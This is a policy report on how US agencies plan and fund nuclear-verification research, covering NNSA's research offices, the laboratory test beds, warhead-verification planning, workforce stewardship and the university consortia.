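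New START expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections. Two months later, Mayhew and colleagues reported that nothing had replaced it. Even so, the administration requested slightly more for NNSA's Monitoring and Verification line for FY2027 than Congress provided for FY2026. At the United Nations, a new group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament should begin work in 2027.

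Mayhew and colleagues also worry about the supply of negotiators. Arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation have all stalled, so few diplomats are learning from experience what verification can and can't do, and research budgets at the laboratories do little to train them.

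## How is the research agenda set?

The State Department negotiates arms-control treaties and the Defense Department sends out the inspectors, but NNSA has most of the money for developing the inspectors' equipment. The people who know what a treaty will need therefore have to persuade another agency to pay to develop it. They rely on a few planning documents, none of which commits anyone to spend money, and on much informal contact.

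This process works reasonably well for some of the problems inspectors already have, especially in IAEA safeguards, but badly for developing tools that a treaty might require in 10 or 20 years. No office is responsible for working out what the whole mission will need by then.

### The people with the needs

The table lists the main documents, as the National Academies described them in 2021.

| Document | Written by | How far it looks ahead | Effect on research funding |
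|---|---|---|---|
| Verification needs document | State Department | Reissued every year | None on other agencies' budgets |
| R&D roadmap | AFTAC | 20 years | Informs NNSA and other funders |
| Research and development plan | IAEA | Long term, without dates | Guides DNN R&D's early safeguards research |
| Development and Implementation Support Programme | IAEA | Near term | Guides NPAC's safeguards projects |
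| Nuclear Defense R&D Strategic Plan | Interagency subcommittee | 5 years | Advisory |
| Goals, Objectives and Requirements documents | DNN R&D | 6 years | General guidance for DNN R&D's own managers |

In November 2020 the State Department's arms-control bureau told the Academies that its efforts to influence other agencies' research through its needs document had been "largely ineffective". The bureau blamed a lack of sustained advocacy and the other agencies' own priorities.

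Defense Threat Reduction Agency inspectors had no document for requesting better equipment for inspections in Russia. They could only raise the need informally with the people they worked with at NNSA. The agency's research arm once helped develop arms-control tools, but from about 2016 it turned to helping military commands counter weapons of mass destruction. The Academies recommended that the Defense Department choose an organization staffed by people who know how inspections go and what nuclear storage sites are like, and have it set requirements for NNSA's arms-control work.

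AFTAC is much better organized. Its roadmap details its technical needs for the next 20 years, and the funding agencies, the laboratories, and universities and companies with security clearances discuss them at its annual forum. AFTAC can plan this far ahead partly because its job changes slowly. It has to detect nuclear explosions whether or not a treaty bans them, while the State Department has to guess what a future treaty will say. But AFTAC has little research money and depends on NNSA to develop what it needs.

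The IAEA's two documents serve different stages of research. Its 2018 research plan sets out long-term needs without a timetable, because of what the agency called the "inherent uncertainty" of planning so far ahead. The plan does not always specify what a new tool would have to do. The support program lists specific projects. The IAEA also sends member states formal requests for help, and American specialists who have worked there come back with a good idea of what inspectors can use. One need the agency described to the Academies was for better ways to measure uranium at plants that handle it in bulk, without taking samples.

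Safeguards research has two advantages over arms-control research. The IAEA inspects facilities every year, so it can describe its problems from experience, and one NPAC office has the specific job of turning research into equipment the agency will accept.

### The interagency plan

The document with the widest scope is the *Nuclear Defense Research and Development Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2020-2024* (2019), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the White House science office co-chair the subcommittee that wrote it. The plan covers subjects including verification, missile defense and recovery from a nuclear attack.

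Verifying warheads is one of the plan's priorities. Under the plan, agencies should explore ways for inspectors to confirm that a weapon is real without learning its design, and should use data science to help assess how many weapons a country has made. The plan lists the departments of Defense, Energy and State as relevant, but it doesn't divide the work among them, set a deadline or give a budget. The State Department has its own Key Verification Assets Fund for preserving important monitoring equipment and encouraging new technology.

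The Academies found the 2019 plan less useful than the roadmaps of 2008 and 2012, which gave success metrics and timelines for each priority and summarized current funding. The 2019 plan has none of these, does not rank its priorities, and does not identify which gaps agencies are already working on. It also came seven years after the previous roadmap, which covered only the period through 2017.

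The council also published the plan late, in December 2019, more than two months into FY2020, the first year it covered. The council acknowledged that agencies had considerably more room to adjust their research in the later years, because budget planning for the earlier ones was further along. The FY2021 budget request was due within weeks, so the plan could realistically influence about three of its five years.

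The White House science office told the Academies that drafting the plan mattered as much as the plan itself, because agencies had to present their work to one another and agree on where they needed help. The council wrote that the plan "should inform, but does not replace" the agencies' own budgeting, and that some tracking of progress would have to be secret. Secrecy may explain why some metrics are missing, but the council's subcommittee did publish metrics in 2008 and 2012.

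A 2015 presidential directive on early warning of nuclear proliferation set up separate procedures for coordinating the agencies. The State Department told the Academies that these procedures were also insufficient, and that senior officials did not meet regularly to coordinate verification research.

### From a need to a project

DNN R&D turns these needs into funding priorities through its Goals, Objectives and Requirements documents, one for each of its research topics. Other agencies and the national laboratories help prepare them, and the managers of each research portfolio use them as general guidance. The documents the Academies received dated from 2013 to 2015 and had a six-year horizon, so they would have expired between 2019 and 2021. Replacements were still in draft in late 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

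Six years is short for DNN R&D, which funds mostly early-stage science and has to start work long before any user can state a formal requirement. An official there said the office's partner agencies concentrate on current operations, which makes it hard to plan ten or more years ahead with them. The office relies heavily on laboratory scientists instead.

The laboratories therefore influence the agenda at several stages. They help write the guidance and then submit proposals under it. They originated some of DNN R&D's largest projects, though others came from the office itself. They also help choose the topics for some of the university consortia. Congress lets the laboratories spend a share of their revenue, usually 6%, on work they select, and they use this money to start new lines of research. In 2015 a task force advising the Secretary of Energy found that these internal funds were the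 only regular source of money for breakthrough ideas on nonproliferation. The Academies concluded that DNN R&D tends to wait for the laboratories to develop an idea before committing its own money.

It makes sense to consult the laboratories because their scientists know what is physically possible, and many stay in the field longer than a presidential administration lasts. But the same organizations help define the problem, propose the solution and receive the funding. The Academies worried less about self-interest than about a small community running short of new ideas. They cited a prize competition on a radiation-detection problem, held first for government laboratory scientists and then for the public. Most of the laboratory entries used traditional physics, while nearly all the public ones used data-science methods such as machine learning.

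DNN R&D's low failure rate also suggests that it chooses projects cautiously. The office expects 20% of its projects to miss their technical goals, but in FY2019 only 6% of its early proliferation-detection projects and none of its projects on nuclear weapons and material security did. The Academies thought this might mean that the office was funding too few risky projects. It could also mean that researchers were setting themselves easy goals.

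DNN R&D created a separate fund for unconventional ideas in 2017, with about $10 million a year. The fund accepted up to five proposals from each laboratory in FY2019 but only two in FY2020, because the limit depended on how much unallocated money the office had. The Academies wrote that the fund felt "somewhat like an afterthought".

### Over the Horizon

NNSA once tried to forecast its needs more systematically. In 2010 it started a project called Over the Horizon, whose staff reviewed studies of proliferation threats and interviewed people in government, industry and nongovernmental organizations. Their first report, in July 2011, covered 2016–2020. NNSA then set up a working group from across its nonproliferation programs, asked outside experts to review the findings, and completed a second study in 2014 covering 2017–2021.

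In October 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticized the project's methods as ad hoc. According to the Academies, the staff had not kept detailed records of the interviews or documented the results of the expert review, which made the forecasts hard to check or improve. Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, replied that the project had been valuable and that a new planning office would manage it. By 2020 the planning office no longer existed, and no third study had followed.

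The first Over the Horizon study covered the next nine years and the second covered the next seven, so neither reached the 10- to 20-year period that the Academies considered most neglected.

### A plan for verifying warheads

NPAC's 2020 Warhead Verification Capability Development Plan is an attempt to prepare for treaties that do not exist yet. It starts from the methods inspectors used under New START.

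Under New START, inspectors never had to prove that an object was a warhead. As the Academies explain, a country had nothing to gain by passing off a harmless object as a warhead, since the object would count toward its limit. Inspectors only had to confirm that objects declared to be non-nuclear were. They could place a neutron detector next to an object and check that it recorded no more radiation than the natural background. This test is fairly simple, and it doesn't need an information barrier to protect secrets because it is not supposed to measure a weapon.

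A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage and warheads for short-range weapons. Inspectors might then need to count the warheads themselves, track them between sites or confirm their destruction. NPAC's plan covers warheads from their time on a missile or bomber through storage, transport, maintenance and dismantlement, and groups the verification methods into three approaches.

| Approach | What it would let inspectors do | Work by 2020 |
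|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirm that an object is not a nuclear weapon | Funded |
| Additional | Confirm that an object is a warhead, and track it through transport and dismantlement | Some methods funded |
| Stretch | Make finer measurements that could support separate limits on particular groups of warheads, with stronger tracking and equipment checks | Nothing significant |

The additional approach needs a way to recognize a warhead without revealing its design. One method checks for an agreed attribute, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, but an object other than a warhead could also contain that much. Another method compares the object's radiation with a template, a secret recording from a reference warhead of the same type. A match is more convincing, but the measurement is more intrusive.

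A treaty that limited the total number of warheads and set a lower limit for one kind would be harder still to verify, because inspectors might have to tell the kinds apart. This would require more detailed measurements, which could also reveal more about the design. Some researchers are developing zero-knowledge methods, which should produce a blank result when a warhead matches its template. In 2021, a slight misalignment could still reveal the warhead's outline, and the methods could not allow for small manufacturing differences between warheads of the same type.

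NPAC had $5 million a year for the whole program, so it understandably began with the easiest work. The approaches are also meant to be combined, so a treaty that needed stretch methods would probably use baseline ones too. DNN R&D, which might have been expected to do the early research for the stretch approach, had largely stopped working on warhead verification. Its campaign to record the radiation signatures of American warheads ended in FY2018, leaving one project in its warhead-verification portfolio. The office met in December 2020 to choose new priorities, and supporting the stretch approach was one possibility.

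The research likely to take longest is at risk of starting last. From 2013 to 2019, the United States and Britain developed a portal monitor, a device that detects nuclear material passing through a doorway or gate. After six years, it could detect 500 grams or more of weapons-grade plutonium and its direction of movement, but researchers still lacked a complete system that could also detect highly enriched uranium and explosives. Formal talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took less than three years. If a stretch method took as long to develop as the portal monitor and work began only when talks opened, the negotiators could finish before it was ready. They would then have to give up the separate limits, accept limits that inspectors could not check properly, or delay the treaty.

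However, inspectors could still use serial numbers or tags to account for declared warheads without proving that each one was real. With a "buddy tag", for example, each declared warhead has a token that stays at the same site, and inspectors arriving at short notice compare the number of tokens with the number of warheads. Motion sensors in the tokens would reveal whether someone had just moved them. Buddy tags could help verify a limit on the total number of warheads without measuring them, but would not show what kind of warhead was in a container. Postponing the stretch work would therefore rule out only some treaties.

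The Academies recommended working on the approaches in parallel whenever possible. This would require either more than the $5 million a year available or slower progress on the baseline. NNSA's 2022 arms control initiative may have since paid for some of the harder work.

The baseline methods would be most useful for a treaty like New START. In September 2025 President Putin offered to extend New START for a year if the United States did the same, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*, but the treaty expired in February 2026.

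### Do the agencies already know what they need?

The leaders of DNN R&D and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency told the Academies in October 2020 that the agencies understood one another's needs and priorities very well. Several agencies added that routine meetings and staff contacts kept everyone informed. This account and the State Department's complaint could both be true, because NNSA could understand what the State Department wanted and still prefer to fund something else.

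The Academies' committee accepted that coordination was somewhat effective, but considered it fragile because it depended so much on personal relationships. The committee also heard no common account from the agencies of what was missing, in the near or longer term. Its main finding was that no meaningful planning process identified needs for the next 10 to 20 years to guide the whole research community.

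Individual agencies look that far ahead. AFTAC has its roadmap, and the National Counterproliferation Center, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' counterproliferation work, told the committee that it analyzed threats "out to 2035 and beyond". In 2020 the center was also comparing research programs with likely future needs, for the first time in more than ten years. None of this work produced a shared list of needs covering safeguards, test monitoring and arms control.

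The Academies proposed that the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, lead a planning process that would update the interagency plan every four years and restore the metrics and timelines. A board of experts from outside the government would recommend priorities for the next 10 to 20 years or more. Together, its members would know the agencies, the laboratories, universities, industry and the users of the equipment.

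This would make long-term needs easier to identify, but not necessarily easier to get funded. The State Department already writes its needs down every year, and AFTAC has a detailed 20-year list, yet both depend on other agencies' budgets. The proposal tries to address this by making advocacy for funding part of the process. Whether that would work depends on how much attention the White House gives to treaties that nobody is negotiating, which changes with each president.

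The Academies looked at more of the existing coordination for their 2023 final report and called it "insufficient, incomplete, or unproven" for identifying longer-term needs. They repeated the proposal, adding the White House science office as a joint leader of the process. Limited resources had led the agencies to put urgent threats ahead of more distant ones. They wrote that the laboratories were trying to meet future needs "insofar as those needs are defined". They also repeated the advice to fund stretch work alongside the baseline and to continue arms-control research "regardless of the international environment".

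NNSA's later plans still cover only about five years. A Department of Energy (2024) nonproliferation plan covers programs and budgets for FY2025–2029, and the projections in the FY2027 budget request end in FY2031. A verification tool that takes ten years to develop, starting now, would be ready in 2036, about five years after those projections end.

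## What do the national laboratories do with the money?

NNSA's research offices pay other organizations to do nearly all of their research. Most of the money goes to national laboratories and weapons plants, project by project, and many of the projects are small. *CNS Pantex|Y-12 Overview* reports that in FY2021 the Pantex plant in Texas and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had 125 nonproliferation and arms-control projects between them, worth $23.9 million, or about $190,000 each on average. Williamson, who wrote the overview and directed the work, had 17 staff and listed six customers, including DNN R&D, NPAC and the Department of Homeland Security.

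The laboratories look for customers much as a consulting firm would. Berkeley Lab hired someone to develop more work in nuclear nonproliferation when security agencies were already giving it about $40 million a year, spread over 20 of its 21 scientific divisions (Berkeley Lab, 2023).

### From a priority to a project

DNN R&D's work on nuclear data shows how a need becomes a project. Nuclear data are measurements of basic quantities, such as how many neutrons a reaction produces. Inspectors need them to calculate the amount of material from a detector reading. The office spent about $90 million on nuclear data between FY2009 and FY2024, according to *Nuclear Data for Nonproliferation Applications*, a presentation by one of its program managers (Matters, 2024).

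Uranium gives off alpha particles as it decays. In uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, some of these particles strike fluorine nuclei and release neutrons. An inspector can estimate how much uranium a container holds by counting the neutrons it emits, but the estimate can't be more accurate than the data on this reaction. At some facilities the uncertainty could amount to several "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb.

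In 2023 the office asked for better measurements of eight isotopes of light elements, including fluorine-19, through a joint funding call with other agencies. Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and two partners won funding to study five of the eight from 2024 to 2028. The next call covered the other three.

The same round of funding supported a one-year project at a single laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, to work out how scientists could measure reactions in short-lived fission products, which are hard to study because they decay so quickly. In February 2024, before that study could have finished, the office asked for proposals to follow it up.

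### Ventures

In 2015–2016, DNN R&D began funding a few much larger projects, which it calls Ventures. Each brings together researchers from several laboratories to work on a long-term problem, often at a test bed. This lets a project combine, for example, a reactor at one laboratory with data specialists at another.

The money does not create more specialists. One of the flagship Ventures applied advanced data analysis to detecting proliferation, and the office's FY2019 annual report called the lack of qualified people across the laboratories a significant challenge for that Venture. The laboratories were competing with companies like Google, where a new software engineer with a bachelor's degree could expect about $189,000 in total compensation in 2019, according to the National Academies.

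### Money for unusual ideas

Sponsors pay indirectly for research that the laboratories choose themselves, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development. At the usual rate of 6%, a laboratory that receives $20 million from DNN R&D could put about $1.2 million toward this research, which may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), where the United States used to test nuclear weapons, have a similar fund that Congress authorized in 2002. Researchers there submit short proposals between February and April, and managers invite full versions of the best ones in May. Funding starts on October 1, so a good idea can get money in about seven months. NNSS managers call the fund their "primary source for discovery and innovation" in national security.

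That description fits the 2015 task force's finding that breakthroughs in nonproliferation depended on discretionary funds. It recommended that the department consider reserving some of its nonproliferation research money for ideas with a high risk of failure but large potential benefits.

NNSA responded in 2017 with a DNN R&D fund for unconventional ideas, called the innovation portfolio. The fund received about $10 million a year, roughly 2% of DNN R&D's budget. A deputy director in the proliferation-detection office manages it for both that office and the detonation-detection office. In 2021 the National Academies suggested giving the portfolio more money, lifting the limit on proposals from each laboratory, and letting universities and companies take part. DNN R&D still listed innovation among its activities in February 2024.

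One advantage of having a laboratory pay for the first try at an idea and a sponsor pay for the second is that scientists can test the idea before anyone in Washington has to defend it. But laboratory managers choose among proposals from every field the laboratory works in, and none of them is responsible for ensuring that arms-control problems get attention. The innovation portfolio could help fill that gap, but it was too small to fill much of it.

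### Test beds

A radiation detector that works in a laboratory may fail next to an industrial plant, where there is background radiation and the operators have their own schedule. Researchers therefore need realistic places, called test beds, to try their instruments. The National Academies listed eight test beds in early 2021.

| Test bed | Year | Location | What researchers study |
|---|---:|---|---|
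| Testbed X | 2009/2010 | Nevada | Handling of uranium |
| Source Physics Experiments | 2010 | Nevada | Waves from underground explosions |
| Moran | 2014 | Idaho National Laboratory | Plutonium processing |
| MINOS | 2017 | Oak Ridge | Signs of reactor operation and fuel reprocessing |
| Low Yield Nuclear Monitoring | 2019 | Nevada | Small or concealed underground tests |
| Advanced Instrumentation Test Bed | 2019 | Boulby, United Kingdom | Monitoring reactors from a distance |
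| ASCINA | 2020 | Oak Ridge and Livermore | Computer models of enrichment |
| VULCAN | 2021 (in development) | Undecided | Detecting work on weapons |

DNN R&D pays for the test beds, sometimes with help from other agencies such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Other federal agencies can use them for free, although they pay for any laboratory staff who take part on their behalf. Some test beds run in campaigns, and the users meet in the months beforehand to agree on a plan. Several agencies can then record the same event and compare their instruments directly.

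NPAC has trained inspection teams at one of the test beds, and students from the university consortia do research at some of them. The Academies recommended looking for ways to open the test beds further to academics, companies and international partners. They also suggested considering outside reviews, or red teams that would play the part of a country trying to cheat.

None of the eight was for verifying warheads, although DNN R&D and NPAC were considering an arms-control test bed in 2020.

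### Explosions in Nevada

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists studying underground explosions have to use conventional explosives. In the Source Physics Experiments, they packed the charges tightly into the rock so that the energy would pass into the ground. Between 2011 and 2016 they fired six charges in one granite borehole, ranging from about 90 kilograms to 5 tons of TNT equivalent. Accelerometers in nearby holes recorded the shock, and seismometers recorded the waves farther away. Four more explosions followed in loose, dry sediment in 2018 and 2019. The largest was about 50 tons, or 3% of the yield of the 1957 Rainier test.

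One of the main questions was where an explosion's shear waves come from. These waves shake the ground at right angles to their direction of travel. Earthquakes produce strong ones, while an explosion in perfectly uniform rock should produce almost none. But the granite explosions produced shear waves very close to the charge, and in computer models, slip along existing cracks in the rock could explain many of them. Cracked rock can therefore make an explosion look somewhat more like an earthquake.

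This matters most for small tests. The surface-wave comparison that solved most of the identification problem in the 1960s works only if the surface waves are strong enough to measure. For very small explosions, analysts rely more on comparing compressional waves with shear waves at nearby stations.

The successor program, Low Yield Nuclear Monitoring, studies small tests that a country might try to hide. In October 2023 its scientists set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel, along with tracers that stood in for the radioactive gases a nuclear test might leak. They recorded seismic waves, sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas from the same event, so they can check models of all four against one another. They still have to allow for the fact that a chemical charge takes up far more space than a nuclear device of the same energy and produces much lower temperatures.

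This work has a good chance of continuing. NNSS's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025) mentions planning for new test beds in Nevada. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy asks for $9.4 million more for detonation detection, in part to speed up research on small, concealed tests.

### A working reactor at Oak Ridge

For MINOS (Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios), researchers at Oak Ridge put sensors around two facilities the laboratory was already running. The High Flux Isotope Reactor bombards target materials with neutrons, and chemists at the nearby Radiochemical Engineering Development Center dissolve the targets and extract the useful isotopes. A country making plutonium for weapons would go through the same two steps, irradiation and then chemical separation.

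The researchers recorded vibration, sound, radiation and other signals outside the buildings, then compared them with the operators' records of what was happening inside. In one study, sound and ground vibration from the reactor's cooling equipment changed with the reactor's power level, so a monitor could learn something about that level without measuring radiation.

MINOS is useful mainly because the researchers can check their answers. For example, they can try to infer from the sensors alone that a shipment has moved from the reactor to the chemical plant, and then look up whether it did. They can also collect data continuously, because Oak Ridge already runs the facilities for other purposes. But a method trained on one reactor's pumps and fans may work badly on another's, and a government with something to hide is unlikely to allow sensors so close to its facilities.

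### The warhead facility at Pantex

The United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear warheads at Pantex. Researchers with the right clearances can test instruments there on complete weapons, plutonium pits (the weapons' cores) and many kinds of high explosive. Williamson lists a large collection of weapon components and highly enriched uranium at Y-12, but complete weapons and pits only at Pantex.

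Verifying dismantlement involves complete weapons, because an inspector would have to follow a warhead into a building, check that the staff had taken it apart, and account for the pieces that came out. Pantex has the bays, cells and storage bunkers where this would happen. Scientists measured W76 warheads there during NNSA's campaign to record warhead signatures. In FY2021, researchers were examining how well sensors could confirm the presence of high explosives in a hypothetical dismantlement.

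Experiments in a working weapons plant are slow and expensive because they must follow the plant's safety and operating procedures. The Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility is meant to be a dedicated place to test equipment and rehearse inspections. It probably began with a disused cell described in ExchangeMonitor's *Pantex building returning to explosive testing after years of semi-retirement* (2022). A radiological accident had contaminated the cell more than 30 years earlier, and workers had since cleaned it up. The plant's contractor was exploring its use for verification research in "a realistic operational environment".

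The cell was a non-nuclear facility in 2022. If it is the same building and is still non-nuclear, researchers could use it for mock-ups and rehearsals but would presumably have to measure real warheads elsewhere in the plant.

The facility was still unfinished in 2026. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) listed completion of a "significant refurbishment" for FY2026, and the following year's request lists it for FY2027. That suggests a delay of at least a year. The late FY2026 appropriation and the cut to NPAC's request could both have contributed.

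### Keeping hands-on skills alive

Good inspectors and analysts learn some of what they know about enrichment plants by working in one. The United States shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and its last government-owned enrichment plant in 2013, and the people who ran them are retiring. The National Academies reported that 40% of the NNSA workforce would be eligible to retire by 2023. Their replacements have mostly worked in laboratories, and DNN R&D warned that the country might lose the ability to recognize early signs of a weapons program.

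NNSA created the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program in FY2020 to replace some of that experience. The program pays for equipment, research and training at the laboratories. Its budget grew from $22.5 million in the first year to $60 million in the second and $125 million by FY2023. The budget stayed at about that level for three years. For FY2026 the administration requested $149.4 million and Congress provided $162 million, about seven times the original budget.

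Much of the program consists of building small versions of plants that the country no longer has. At the Uranium Science and Technology Center, which Oak Ridge leads, scientists will run pilot-scale equipment that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. The FY2026 plan was to install and test the equipment for the center's latest laboratories, and the FY2027 plan is to start operating it. According to Berkeley Lab's *NSP Initiatives*, the center will be open to the whole federal government and to universities.

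Another project, Athena, modernizes facilities for recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads it, with three other laboratories. A third project develops computer models of gas centrifuges. The funding increase requested for FY2027 would pay for an upgrade to the classified computer at Oak Ridge that runs such models. The program also trains future technical leaders and was due to recruit its fourth group of trainees in FY2027.

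This has reduced funding for other research. In the FY2026 request, the Department of Energy proposed cutting Proliferation Detection by $36.4 million, partly to pay for stewardship. Congress rejected most of that cut, but the stewardship budget rose by $37.1 million that year while DNN R&D's total rose by $30.9 million, so funding for the rest of the office's work fell slightly.

The money is easier to justify for detecting secret weapons programs than for verifying arms control. Someone who has run centrifuges is more likely to notice what is odd about a suspicious plant, and could also help design IAEA safeguards. Following a warhead through dismantlement takes different skills, and none of the program's main projects focuses on them.

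The program's results are also hard to judge from outside. DNN R&D said it would assess the laboratories' abilities every year and report to the Secretary of Energy. The Academies wanted those assessments to look at least ten years ahead and to include the laboratory leaders' views.

### Why laboratories, and what they miss

The strongest reason to use the laboratories is that they can give researchers access to plutonium pits and retired warheads, which universities and companies cannot. Many of the results are also secret, so the people who do the work need clearances.

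The laboratories can also keep a team together for longer than most research grants last. Five laboratories were working on a project on nuclear fission products, due to run from 2019 to 2026, through two changes of president. Laboratory staff also carry knowledge between agencies because they work for several at once.

But researchers without clearances can try out detectors at one of Y-12's test sites. They can use samples of uranium enriched to as much as 93%, and devices that imitate the radiation from 5 or 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A University of Michigan team has taken measurements there.

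A National Academies committee disagreed with NNSA officials and laboratory scientists, who repeatedly told it that their mission was unique and had little to do with the problems industry faces. Diamond companies, for example, track stones from mine to shop, which resembles tracking nuclear material. Drug companies have to draw conclusions from small amounts of expensive data, as do analysts looking for rare signs of proliferation.

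DNN R&D's dealings with industry were largely limited to a small-business program required by Congress, which made up less than 4% of its research spending. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which does more late-stage development, sent 30% to 35% of its research money to companies. DNN R&D was particularly short of industry contacts in data science, where commercial methods were changing fast.

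At least one research field has also become more closed. Seismologists who work on test monitoring used to hold a large annual review that many academics and companies attended. Several smaller meetings with restricted attendance have replaced it.

The criticism that the work is evolutionary, improving existing methods instead of finding new ones, is harder to assess. The nuclear data projects are evolutionary by design, and they are worth funding because a smaller error in a neutron measurement leaves less material unaccounted for. Scientists can also use data from MINOS and the Nevada explosions to test new ideas, not only old ones. The better evidence for the criticism is that the office reserved little money for risky proposals and few of its projects failed.

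Secrecy makes it harder to bring in new people. DNN R&D reported that it had trouble finding real problems it could share with outsiders. The Academies suggested giving outsiders invented problems with the same structure, as the intelligence agencies' research arm does in its public competitions. Cleared staff would then apply the winning algorithms to the real data.

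## What do the university consortia do, and what have they produced?

DNN R&D, NNSA's research office, pays universities to do basic research and train students who may later work at the national laboratories. It used to fund university projects through open calls for proposals. Since 2011 it has relied mainly on consortia, making 11 awards normally worth $25 million each.

One of the clearest scientific results is a set of methods for checking that a warhead is real without learning how it is built. Much of the early work was done under an arms-control verification award that ended in 2020, and no current consortium focuses mainly on arms-control verification. The consortia have also supported hundreds of students, but NNSA has no figures showing how many would have entered the field anyway.

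### Eleven awards

Congress set up the Integrated University Program in 2009. The program gave NNSA $15 million a year for university work until 2019, and Congress renewed it under a new name for 2021.

| Consortium | Lead university | Years of awards | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Science and Security Consortium | California, Berkeley | 2011, 2016, about 2021, 2025 | Basic nuclear science and training |
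| Consortium for Nonproliferation Enabling Capabilities | North Carolina State | 2014 | Data science and other new technologies |
| Consortium for Verification Technology (CVT) | Michigan | 2014 | Arms-control verification and safeguards |
| Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification (MTV) | Michigan | 2019 | Detecting nuclear materials, production and explosions |
| Consortium for Enabling Technologies and Innovation | Georgia Tech | 2019, 2024 | Data science and new kinds of sensors |
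| Consortium for Nuclear Forensics | Florida | 2023 | Tracing nuclear material and bomb debris |
| Enabling Capabilities in Technology Consortium | Tennessee, Knoxville | 2024 | Basic science for nonproliferation |

The funding terms have hardly changed. Each consortium gets $5 million a year for five years, or "up to" that amount in the two awards that NNSA (2024) announced. The members share the money, so each university's share is fairly small. An even split would give each of the 16 universities in NNSA's Florida consortium for nuclear forensics about $310,000 a year (NNSA, 2023).

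DNN R&D chooses the topics for most of the consortia after consulting the national laboratories. According to the National Academies, it does not ask university researchers for ideas when it drafts the call for proposals. The Berkeley consortium has always had a broader mandate to train students in nuclear science. NNSA renewed it for the third time in December 2025, with nine universities and six laboratories working on nuclear physics, chemical engineering, materials, nuclear engineering and radiation detection (NNSA 2025).

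The laboratories take part in every consortium but get almost none of the money. DNN R&D bars the consortia from passing funds to them and gave the Academies three reasons: Congress intended the grants for universities, the students are supposed to join laboratory projects that DNN R&D already funds, and the overhead on sending money to a laboratory through a university would be prohibitive. The office gives the laboratories a total of $1 million a year to manage the relationship, but that does not cover research or mentoring, so a laboratory scientist who supervises a student has to do it on another project's budget. The Academies recommended paying the mentors.

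Descriptions of the program's purpose vary. NNSA's *Nuclear Science and Engineering Consortium for Nonproliferation* (2025), the call for the latest Berkeley award, describes basic research as the primary purpose and training as a secondary benefit. When MTV began, its director, Sara Pozzi, said that most of its money would go to student fellowships, internships and travel, according to the University of Michigan's *Nuclear nonproliferation*. The two accounts are compatible, since graduate students do much of the research. But the Academies were concerned that such a focus on students makes too little use of their professors' expertise.

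### Arms control loses its consortium

CVT was the only consortium with arms-control verification as its main subject, though part of its funding was for safeguards and for computer models that help detect underground nuclear tests. NNSA announced the award on March 31, 2014, for research on "nuclear arms control verification technologies, including nuclear safeguards effectiveness", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant to Improve Nuclear Arms Control*. The award ran until 2019, and NNSA gave the consortium another year to spend what was left.

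Its successor, MTV, kept "verification" in its name but had a different emphasis. Its three research areas were particle detection, secret weapons production and nuclear explosions. One project was part of an American and British effort to monitor reactors from far away by detecting antineutrinos, particles that pass easily through the Earth. Another looked for traces of nuclear activity in plants, and a third used smartphone microphones to detect low-frequency sound from explosions.

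The program for MTV's March 2024 workshop (MTV (2024)) lists 63 research talks and posters, nearly all by students. Judging by the titles, one is clearly about protecting secrets during an inspection, and two others concern portable neutron instruments of a kind that could be used on warheads. The rest include work on copper in moss, sound waves from the Tonga eruption and a virtual-reality game about finding radiation. Titles are a rough guide, because a better neutron detector could help with almost any kind of inspection, but arms control was evidently a small part of the work.

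NNSA doesn't seem to have announced when MTV ended. MTV's five years would have run out in 2024, but a scientist at Savannah River National Laboratory still had an MTV affiliation that October, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Staton, 2024). MTV may have had an extra year, as CVT did. It is no longer among the four consortia that DNN R&D supports, which are at Berkeley, Florida, Georgia Tech and Tennessee. As the two 2019 awards were expiring, NNSA made new awards to Georgia Tech, which already held one of them, and to Tennessee, which in effect replaced Michigan.

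None of the four consortia has arms-control verification as its main subject. NNSA mentions arms control in its announcements mostly as a field that graduates might enter. Georgia Tech's new award covers data science, environmental analysis and emerging technologies (Malone 2024, *Georgia Tech Wins Second $25 Million Award to Support Nuclear Nonproliferation Research*). Princeton, whose researchers developed one of the main methods for checking warheads, belonged to both Michigan consortia but is in none of the current ones. MIT, which developed the main alternative, belongs to three.

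### Degrees and jobs

In September 2020, DNN R&D told the Academies that in their first ten years the consortia had supported at least 250 undergraduates and more than 500 graduate students. These students had earned 440 degrees, including 169 doctorates. More than 250 had taken jobs related to nonproliferation, more than 115 of them at the national laboratories.

No comparable total exists for later years, only figures for single consortia and laboratories. The University of Michigan counted more than 290 students in CVT over the consortium's five years. It also counted more than 40 people with doctorates or postdoctoral positions who went on to laboratories, industry, government or universities. MTV planned to involve at least 200 students. Georgia Tech's first consortium supported more than 70 laboratory internships, and its second plans to train more than 50 graduate students. Savannah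 River, which has not been a partner in every consortium, had hired only three participants by October 2024, two of them as postdoctoral researchers.

Some students get experience that a university could not offer. In July 2023, five students and a professor from three universities spent a week measuring radiation from nuclear material in the highest security category, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NCERC Provides Unique Opportunities for University Student Researchers*. The laboratory organized the visit for three of the consortia.

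None of these figures measures what the program added. Someone who chooses a doctorate in nuclear engineering is already more likely than most people to work at a national laboratory. The totals include students whom the consortia supported only "in part", and DNN R&D already funded university research before 2011. NNSA also runs a graduate fellowship and a separate program, with about $6.5 million a year, to recruit safeguards specialists. To estimate the effect of the consortia, NNSA would need to know how many similar students took these jobs before 2011, or what happened to applicants who narrowly missed getting support.

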